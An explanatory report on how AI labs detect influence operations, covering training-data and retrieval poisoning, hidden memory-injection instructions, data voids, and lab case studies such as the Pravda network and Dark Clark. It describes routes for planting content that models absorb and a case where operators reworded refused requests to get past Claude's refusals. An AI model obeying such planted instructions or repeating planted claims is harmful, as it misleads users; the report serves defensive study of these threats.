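# AI Labs as Detectors of Influence Campaigns Aimed at Their Models

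## How content reaches an AI model and who can see it happen

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Governments, political parties and marketing firms with paying clients all run such operations. In a simple one, a hundred social media accounts might pose as ordinary citizens of one country and push the same opinion in the same week. Threat intelligence is the work of identifying hostile actors, their methods and their infrastructure, and passing that knowledge to those who can act on it. Investigators often share indicators, which are traces of an operation such as a domain, an account name or an internet address. Security firms and social media companies did threat intelligence work long before chatbots existed. AI labs, the companies that develop the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT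 and Claude, now do it too.

The labs' public reporting began on February 14, 2024, with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had worked with Microsoft's threat intelligence team to close the accounts of five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models for tasks such as translation, debugging and research. The reporting first covered propaganda on May 30, 2024, when OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published similar reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026.

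Most of this reporting concerns people who used a model as a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). In all seven, the harm starts with somebody using Claude. A campaign aimed at a model tries to change what the model learns or answers, and it need not start that way. The two are easy to confuse because one group can do both, for instance by having a chatbot write articles and then publishing them for other chatbots to pick up. Much of the difficulty of detection arises because a propagandist needs only a website to try to get a model to repeat an article to strangers, whereas having a model write the article requires access to that model, usually through an account.

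### From a web page into the model's weights

A hypothetical article on a site that imitates a local newspaper falsely accuses a minister in a small country of buying a villa with public money.

An article's path into a model's training data starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Some labs run their own crawlers. Developers also use public archives, above all Common Crawl, a huge collection of saved web pages that anyone can download. Outside audits such as DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) depend on that public access. Developers then typically try to filter out spam, near-identical copies and poor-quality text, and they may exclude whole sites. The remaining text becomes training data.

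During training, the model reads text and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation a little more likely. The software repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Training on the villa article slightly changes the odds that the model will connect this minister with a villa, but the model holds no file containing the article. A single page seldom changes those odds much. Many pages with the same claim change them more, provided that the filters let them through.

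Little is publicly known about how well the filters work. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, noted in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that outsiders do not know whether the people who build training datasets try to remove the mass duplicates that a propaganda network produces. Practices may differ between developers.

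Training-data poisoning means placing content where developers will collect it for training, in order to change the trained model. The American Sunlight Project coined a looser term, LLM grooming, for mass publishing intended to shape the output of large language models. It had in mind the Pravda network, a large set of automated pro-Russia websites. The group distinguished grooming from ordinary search optimization by its malign intent, and from data poisoning by how covert it is. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, distinguishes grooming from poisoning somewhat differently. Classical poisoning corrupts a dataset that the developer has curated, while grooming floods the public sources from which developers take their data. Danet also counts content that a model picks up through search, so the term describes a style of campaign that can use either training data or search. Because the definition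 depends on intent, it is hard for a detector to apply. A page written to mislead readers may be word for word the same as one written for crawlers to collect.

This route usually takes months. Our article has to be online when a crawler visits and get into the dataset before the developer closes it. The developer then has to finish training the model and release it. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, describes grooming as continuing after release, as models go on taking in new material from the internet. That is true of chatbots that search the web, but a model's weights don't change until the developer trains it again.

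Influence through training data is also hard to reverse. In the *Columbia Journalism Review* column *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?*, Anika Collier Navaroli points out that citations and sources vanish once a text has become training data. A developer can leave the page out of the next dataset, so Navaroli overstates the problem in adding that the company keeps the information forever. But properly removing the influence from a model already in use means retraining its weights, an expensive job that no lab would do over one false story. The developer can more cheaply train the model further on the correct answer or filter its output, though somebody must first notice the wrong answer.

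### From a search result into an answer

The same article can reach a reader today if a search engine has indexed it. When a user asks a chatbot whether the minister is corrupt, the system decides whether the question calls for a web search. If it does, the system sends one or more queries, receives a list of pages and copies passages from some of them into the model's context, the text the model works from while it writes. The model then writes an answer, often with links, from the question, the passages and what its weights already contain. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The weights do not change, and the process starts again with the next user's question.

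Retrieval poisoning means placing content where a chatbot's web search will find it and use it in an answer. A survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), distinguishes between a source being retrieved, used and cited. A source can shape the whole structure of an answer without being linked, or be linked without contributing anything. The outcome also depends on whether the system searches at all, the engine, the date, the user's location, the wording of the question and chance. So a tester who asks about the villa once and gets a clean answer has learned little.

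Legitimate businesses use the same techniques. Generative engine optimization is writing and structuring web content so that AI systems will cite it. The term comes from *GEO* (2023), in which Aggarwal and colleagues worried that chatbots were replacing search engines and that publishers could not see how they worked. The paper offered a way to measure and raise a page's visibility in chatbot answers, and reported gains of up to 40 percent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* notes that this gain is relative and comes from a simulator that had already put five documents into the model's context. The figure therefore applies only to how the model chooses among pages it already has, not to whether a search would find the page, although people often repeat it as though it promised a high ranking in ChatGPT.

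Honest optimizers and propagandists both change the text that the engine reads, so technique alone cannot tell them apart. The survey proposes judging them by truthfulness, disclosure, whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, and whether the text contains hidden instructions. These tests are sensible, but an automated system could apply only the last with much confidence.

Whether our villa article reaches a chatbot depends heavily on how many other pages cover the same person. A search for a famous politician returns established newspapers, with the planted page far below them. A search for an obscure minister may return only three results, including the planted page. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, coined the term data void in 2018 for search terms like the minister's name, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how people with an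 agenda exploit them. Here, a data void means a topic with so little reliable coverage that a few planted pages can dominate search results. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells AI developers data on false claims, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains that when a topic has no mainstream coverage, a chatbot retrieves from the sites that do cover it, some of which exist to spread disinformation. Breaking news is also a data void until reliable reporting arrives.

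Web content can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval within hours. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion article on a national-security site, describes a test by Chinese state television in which investigators flooded the web with reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker. Chatbots were recommending the tracker the same day, and some still did a day after the fake was exposed.

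Undoing it can be equally quick, because once the operator of the search tool blocks the domain, the next answer no longer draws on it. GDI suggests that operators keep an up-to-date list of sites tied to hostile states and exclude them. Sadeghi sees two limits to blocking. New domains can appear the next day, and other sites repeat the same claim, so the chatbot may cite one of those instead. GDI also accepts that a chatbot may quote a hostile state's site if it names the source clearly and gives the context, including a rebuttal where the claim needs one.

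### Content in a user's memory or session

Some content reaches an assistant through neither training nor search. Many assistants save facts and preferences about a user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that hide an instruction behind a helpful-looking button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant and instructs it to remember the company as a trusted source. A document that the user asks the assistant to summarize can also carry a hidden instruction. These instructions take effect immediately and last across conversations if the assistant stores them, but otherwise their effect ends with the session. They reach one user at a time, and that user can delete them from the list of saved memories, but most people have no reason to look there.

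### Who can see what

Anthropic says it may see an operation that uses its model while the operators are still planning and writing, whereas a social media company generally sees it only once the content is circulating. After the operation goes live, Anthropic relies on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models.

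If the people behind the villa article wrote it by hand or with another company's model, the lab whose chatbot repeats it has no account to investigate. It does have its crawl data and its retrieval logs, which record the pages its chatbot fetched. To find the article, someone has to search those records with some idea of what to look for.

| Observer | What it can look at | Training route | Search route |
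|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Its customers' accounts and prompts, its crawls and filters, its retrieval logs | Can check whether a page entered its own training data | Sees which pages its own chatbot fetched and cited; blind to other labs' chatbots |
| Social media platform | Accounts, posts, signs of coordination, audience size | Blind | Blind, apart from links to planted pages that people share |
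| Government agency | Intelligence, company and domain records, whatever the law lets it demand | Sees the publishing sites; blind to datasets unless a lab hands them over | Can question chatbots as any user can; no logs |
| Outside researchers | Websites, domain records, public web archives, answers to their own test questions | Can find a page in a public archive; cannot tell whether a lab's filters kept it | See the answers and links they receive; blind to other users' conversations and to pages used without a link |
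| Journalists | Leaked documents, contracts, public filings, insiders | May learn who paid and why; seldom whether it worked | Same view as researchers, plus evidence of intent |

A few companies appear in two rows. Google and Meta both run large platforms and develop models, so in principle either could match a suspicious cluster of accounts with the pages its chatbot is fetching.

Government agencies can spot a campaign early from what it publishes. VIGINUM, the French service that monitors foreign digital interference, described the wider network to which the Pravda sites belong in February 2024, a year before the American Sunlight Project's report. Such an agency can examine domains, shared hosting and copied text without any lab's help, but the labs hold the evidence of whether a model took in any of the content.

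Researchers can see less of what chatbots tell users than of what spreads on social media. Sadeghi observes that when a chatbot repeats a false claim, the exchange is private, so there is no post to flag and there are no engagement figures to analyze. Researchers can put their own questions to the chatbot and count the bad answers, but they cannot count how many users asked about the same subject or see what those users read. Journalists can use a contract or a leaked plan to establish that somebody meant to influence AI systems, which questioning a chatbot cannot prove.

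The memory route barely fits the table. Microsoft's researchers found the hidden instructions by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic, where security companies routinely look and the other observers mostly do not. Both the user and the company that runs the assistant can also look at what it has stored.

Detecting a campaign that reaches a model through its training data depends almost entirely on the lab. A lab that suspects a domain can search its datasets for pages from that domain. Tracing a suspect answer back to the pages responsible is much harder, because the model's weights don't include a list of sources.

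## Lab reports on influence operations that used their models

A lab has far better evidence when the propagandist is a customer. The lab can see the account's phone number or payment details, its history of internet addresses, and every prompt and reply in order. Almost all of the labs' published cases of influence operations start from such records.

### How an account investigation runs

Suppose the people behind the villa article had asked a chatbot to write it, along with forty comments from imaginary neighbors. The lab would first need a reason to look at their account among many millions. Often an automated system flags the account. Anthropic trains its detection systems to recognize the tasks involved in building an influence operation, such as planning the campaign, choosing its targets and writing the material. Sometimes the lab gets a tip from outside. Two of the nine influence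 cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report began this way. OpenAI reported a repeat offender in Kenya, and researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner reported an operator in the Central African Republic.

An investigator then reads the account's history, because a single prompt seldom shows whether the user is running an influence operation. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity involves requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. The Kenyan operator had Claude produce batches of exactly 50 tweets that read like spontaneous praise for a cabinet secretary, and used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

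Labs usually recognize an operation from surrounding details, such as prompts in one language and output in another, a reporter with an invented biography, or an instruction to hide any sign that the writer is Russian. Some operators are also careless. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users of three Iranian accounts got foreign phone numbers and used VPNs to disguise their location. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was.

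Next the investigators look for the generated text in public. An exact match of a whole sentence is strong evidence, since strangers rarely write the same thirty words. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation that the company named "Fish Food", run by ChatGPT users with ties to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. One of them asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of the seven on X, under six different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI attributed the difference to the size of the following, not to the AI writing. It acknowledged that it could not confirm how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the six accounts.

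Investigators often can only partly determine who is responsible for an influence operation. One of Anthropic's cases concerned about 70 news sites that looked independent. All of them ran on a single hosting deployment, and their domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Anthropic used this evidence to tie the sites to one Claude account, and it traced the operation to a French advertising agency, LKM Company. The sites' coverage of the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda suggested a paying client with a stake in it. Anthropic could not identify the client and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

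The lab then closes the accounts and uses what it has learned to write detection rules that flag the same habits if the operator returns. Many operators return. One person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. Last, the lab releases indicators, which in the French case included a sample of the domains, the X account paired with each site and the identifier of the shared deployment.

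### The Breakout Scale

Labs usually finish a case study with a rating on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale lets investigators compare operations without measuring changes in people's beliefs, which is very hard. Nimmo is now principal investigator at OpenAI, where he helps apply the scale.

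| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without leaving one community |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media carry the material |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

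To choose between Two and Three, a lab needs to know which accounts belong to the operation, and it may not know. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi case Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It also found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels. If the operator controlled all the channels, Two would be the better rating.

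The scale also measures exposure, not persuasion. An article on a news site with a handful of readers can be enough for a Four. OpenAI gave that rating to "No Bell", a pro-Russian effort in Africa whose Facebook pages had few followers but whose articles appeared on African news sites.

### Why the lab loses sight of an operation once it is live

Anthropic can see the early stages of an operation but not what happens after publication, because the model only returns text to the user's screen or program. The user then pastes it into X, emails it to an editor or reads it out on the radio, none of which leaves a trace in the user's Anthropic account. The user may also rewrite the text first or throw it away. The platforms hold the evidence of who saw it.

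Some operators, however, keep using the model after launch. In one Anthropic case, people connected to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK set up an AI agent built on Claude to impersonate a real activist on Telegram. The agent analyzed about 8,400 of the activist's posts and then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, so Anthropic's records contained part of the operation itself.

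More often, the operators return to the model to write up their results for a boss. A lab can learn from these reports about events on platforms it can't see, though the operators want to look good. In a case concerning Malaysia, a dashboard the operators built with Claude Code showed millions of likes and views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

### OpenAI's cases

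In 2026 OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterward became prime minister. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included using fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to complain to Japanese politicians about her views on immigration. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

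That report mentioned a hashtag meaning roughly "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi. A hashtag this unusual links posts to the operation nearly as well as an exact text match. Few people had seen the memes. The most popular one on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. According to the user, the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so the investigators probably saw only what was left.

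The user's other reports described a much larger operation, with 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams elsewhere, and more than 100 tactics. By its own count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove most of these claims, but some of them fit the public record. For example, the user described mass-posting a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. Other claims, such as the claim that operatives had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, could leave no public trace.

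The reports also described teams running open-weights models, mostly Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines. None of the anti-Takaichi material that OpenAI found appeared to come from its models. OpenAI learned of the large operation because one person in it asked for help with its paperwork.

OpenAI's June 2026 report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two smaller groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Posing as Americans, they generated comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising household electricity bills, and accounts on X posted these alongside links to genuine news stories. The second group attacked US tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out Xi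 Jinping. OpenAI connected this group to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. The evidence was circumstantial. The accounts reposted one another's material, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. OpenAI rated the activity Category One and found little or no engagement with most of the posts.

In the August case, AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a fake institution. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky and published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles credited to the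 institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name, such as a paper on migration credited to an Australian professor of food science.

ChatGPT had not written any of the articles on the site. Some of the text looked like machine translation from a Slavic language. One article called Germany's former three-party government "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

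On October 8 OpenAI published two more cases under the title *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a persona who appeared to run a Latin American research platform called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used the persona to hire, pay and direct real researchers, and that the center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The researchers apparently did not know their employer was Russian.

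Other parts of Dark Clark were cruder. Operators posing as education officials in Lima emailed schools in Peru and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, the wartime nationalist leader whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators, some schools complied and sent photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

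Lautman reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation at that level the company had disrupted. A reply from a member of the European Parliament could justify that rating. Even so, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most instances OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it.

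The Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", was closer to ordinary public relations. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names between July 2025 and October 2026, in about a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies. 何 (2026), in *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體*, reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Four and regarded it as influence work for hire.

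Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both operations looked much like complex influence operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. In May 2026, Google similarly reported no breakthrough capability for information operations.

### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its nine influence cases vary widely in size and purpose.

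| Who was behind it | What they made or ran | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake local news sites | Two |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | A daily stream of pro-Russian radio content | Four |
| An Istanbul technology company with a platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and voter targeting in all 222 constituencies | Two |
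| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign manuals, personas and databases of targets | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh who favored the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| People connected to the exiled Iranian group MEK | The impersonated activist, and profiles of people inside Iran | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Batches of tweets in the voice of ordinary citizens | One |
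| An operator with links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written testimony for a UN council | Three |

The French agency had the most industrial setup. Its software sent Claude prompts that specified a fixed output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, and then published the results automatically. The network put out at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original, and others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. The operators sometimes had the same story slanted in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had invented reporters and its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. Anthropic's investigators noticed signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when several sites published almost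 identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Hardly any real readers engaged with the content.

The Russian state-media case involved four accounts. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles and amplified defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user wrote tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts for live television from material supplied by Russian newswires, the defense ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one of these scripts went on air. When the model marked claims as unverified, one operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

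Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published content, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy, but could not tell what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. This is the only one of the nine cases without a Breakout rating, although Anthropic reports that the widest genuine reach occurred where state media distributed the material. The Breakout scale suits an operation that starts with no audience and tries to gain one, and it is not obvious what "breaking out" would mean for a television channel. Leaving the rating off was therefore reasonable, but a reader who compares only the ratings will miss what may be the most widely seen content in the report.

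### How far to trust the cases

These reports are good evidence that particular groups did particular things, but poor evidence of how common such operations are, because the labs choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Neither company publishes figures such as how many accounts it investigated, how many suspicions it could not confirm or how many operations it believes it missed, so nine cases in nine months might be nearly all of the operations or one in a hundred. An increase in cases in next year's report could come from more propaganda, more investigators or a lower threshold for publication.

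The reports are also biased toward operators who make mistakes or don't much care about discovery. The Iranian users named their own institutions, and the Chinese official pasted internal reports into an American company's product. A disciplined group that runs an open-weights model on its own computers has no account for a lab to close. The consistently low engagement is therefore hard to interpret, since nobody can rate the operations that went unnoticed. Influence operations may usually fail, as Anthropic suggests, but a lab that bans one early will also find a small audience because the operation hadn't had time to build a larger one.

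The lab often estimates an operation's reach itself from partial evidence, and it can be wrong. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisited a Russian operation that the company had earlier rated Category Three, based on partnerships that VIGINUM and others later showed were probably fictional. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but it relied on outside findings. Dark Clark carries the same risk of error because, according to Lautman, the operators' reports to their superiors exaggerated some successes and took credit for events in which the operators had no part. OpenAI itself confirmed that the articles about the Peruvian schools had appeared, but Lautman's cited source for the schools' participation is the operators' own reports.

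Outsiders can't check the prompts, but in the Burke Institute case journalists and scholars could test the public half of OpenAI's account, and it held up well. Fortune (2026) found a listed author who hadn't known the site was using her name, and noticed that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, by a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, reports that the site claimed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Fortune also found nothing published before October 2025 in archived copies of the site. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's sample, which includes articles from September 2025, unless the institute backdated some or the archive missed a few weeks.

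This evidence shows that the institute was a sham library with borrowed names, but not that Russians ran it. The public evidence of Russian control is a handful of linguistic slips, and the rest is in ChatGPT accounts that only OpenAI can read. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. OpenAI noted that some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and said it could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. The attribution to Russia is probably right, since OpenAI had the prompts, which were in Russian and included instructions to hide that fact, but readers have to trust OpenAI's account of them.

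Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a network that grew out of the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, and claimed credit for stunts that earlier reporting had linked to it. Lautman recounts two outside investigations into the network. In February, the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported, from leaked documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. In July, researchers at INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark, and the invoices do not settle the question. Still, a lab's records and leaked documents are independent sources, so any agreement between them is strong evidence. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes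 that the case also provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

Labs also have interests in what they publish, and the June report is the clearest case. OpenAI depends on large data centers and is helping to build them, and it chose to publish an investigation into people who were stirring up opposition to them. The introduction describes AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Someone who dislikes the data center planned for their town could fairly worry that the report makes local objections look like Chinese propaganda. A story about Chinese interference also suits a company that wants Washington's support against Chinese competitors.

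OpenAI has a decent answer to the charge that it was trying to discredit its critics. It calls the debate legitimate, acknowledges that the concerns about energy prices already existed, and gives the operation the lowest possible rating. Nimmo told CyberScoop that it looked like a foreign operation "jumping onto the bandwagon of a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate". A company determined to discredit its critics would have claimed more. But OpenAI's decision to give this finding a stand-alone report is harder to defend, because two networks that almost nobody saw would not normally deserve one. OpenAI argues that the targeting matters more than the reach, and cites earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth mining companies as a precedent.

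Modest impact ratings are weaker evidence of candor than they first appear, because a lab whose model helped write propaganda has its own reasons to be pleased that nobody read it. Labs' publication of details that embarrass them is stronger evidence. Anthropic disclosed that when Claude refused a request, the Malaysian operators negotiated cleaner wording and kept building toward the same capability. OpenAI's Category Five rating for Dark Clark is also unflattering. Labs also publish indicators that outsiders can partly check. Anyone can look up the registration dates of the French network's sample domains and read the articles. Such checks confirm that a network exists, and sometimes who owns it, but not what its operators asked Claude to do.

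Labs do not always release enough for even that much. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not name any of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles. It may have had good reasons, since the editors had been deceived. Without the names, no reader can judge whether the nearly 100 articles were propaganda, and the outlets' own readers cannot tell which articles to distrust.

### Whether any case was aimed at a model

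As OpenAI and Anthropic describe these cases, none of the operators was trying to change what a model learns or answers. They used models to write, translate, plan and report, and their intended audiences were people. The operations in OpenAI's June report targeted OpenAI's reputation and public opinion about data centers, though the report's title and its conclusion, which mentions influence operations that "come for AI", could suggest that they targeted models. A post claiming that ChatGPT leaks its users' data attacks the company whether or not a chatbot ever reads it. Anthropic's report also covers illicit distillation, which copies a model's abilities without changing its answers.

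Several of the operations nevertheless built what a campaign aimed at models would need. The French network comes closest. Its operators designed the articles to raise their sites' search rankings, so each one had to contain internal links. A chatbot may retrieve a page that ranks well for a Congolese mining deal, and with thousands of articles in about 20 languages, at least some of the sites probably filled data voids. Anthropic reports no sign that the agency had chatbots in mind, but optimizing for search would have the same effect without that intent.

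The Breakout Scale doesn't account for this possibility. Anthropic rated the French network Category Two because people ignored it, but a crawler can collect a page that nobody has read. A site with no human visitors would stay at the bottom of the scale even if a popular chatbot repeated its claims to thousands of users, until somebody noticed the answers.

Other cases would defeat the simplest defense against planted content, a list of hostile sites for the search tool to exclude. The Malaysian operation ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, that republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets, including Xinhua, CGTN and Sputnik, with the attribution removed. A chatbot operator that blocked Sputnik would still have let through the Sputnik articles on Malaysia Pulse. The Iranian operators placed their work in legitimate publications, which no sensible developer would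 exclude. The Burke Institute surrounded its sovereignty index with genuine scholarship copied from Cambridge University Press and the Migration Policy Institute, so a filter based on prose quality would probably have approved most of the site.

These reports do not show that campaigns aimed at models are rare, because the labs found these cases through their customers' accounts. The closest thing to evidence of such a campaign is the indicators, which include the French network's domains. A lab could search its own training data and retrieval logs for those domains. Anthropic shares them with other companies so that they can act against the network, but does not mention searching its own data.

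## Campaigns that publish content for AI models to read

The people who uncovered these campaigns worked outside the labs and had no access to prompts. They relied on contracts, legal filings and website design or, when those were unavailable, on how much the campaigns published. Unlike a contract, publication volume cannot establish a campaign's purpose; it can only make one purpose more likely than others.

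### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the largest of these campaigns, but the evidence of its intent is the weakest. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in a report that the American Sunlight Project dates to February 12, 2024. VIGINUM called the network Portal Kombat and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025. The sites publish almost no original material. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes software that copies Telegram channels and Russian state outlets such as TASS, RIA Novosti and RT, translates the material into more than eighty languages and publishes it on more than 150 websites.

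On February 3, 2026, for instance, twenty of the sites and nine Telegram channels carried a story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had described the front line as "catastrophic" in a phone call with the Belgian prime minister. They cited Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place. A chatbot that searched for the call that week would have found little except copies of the story.

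The Pravda network spread during 2024 to new countries and languages in Europe, Africa and Asia, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). NewsGuard put its output that year at 3.6 million articles, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. The Finnish company CheckFirst then worked out how the sites' software delivers articles and used this to count them hourly. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* introduced the count with a total of more than 3.7 million. The total had reached 5,089,708 by August 8, 2025, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*. *Link by link* (2025), from ISD, a London research group that studies extremism and disinformation, gives about 6 million for November. The last two figures imply at least 7,000 new articles a day.

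Few people visit the Pravda network's sites. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* cites traffic estimates of 955 unique visitors a month for the main English site and 1,006 for the one about NATO. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project reasoned that the network was probably publishing for machines, because it had so much output and so few readers. NewsGuard described the network as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". Euromaidan Press also quotes a Kremlin pundit: "By pushing Russian narratives, we can actually change worldwide AI." The quotation shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but not that TigerWeb was acting on it.

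The inference is reasonable but far from certain. A failed propaganda site also has few visitors, and with automatic copying and translation, publishing another thousand articles costs almost nothing. DFRLab's reporting supports a different purpose, getting sanctioned outlets' work past European blocks. ISD dates the network's launch to 2014, years before there were chatbots worth targeting, though its 2024 expansion came after ChatGPT's release.

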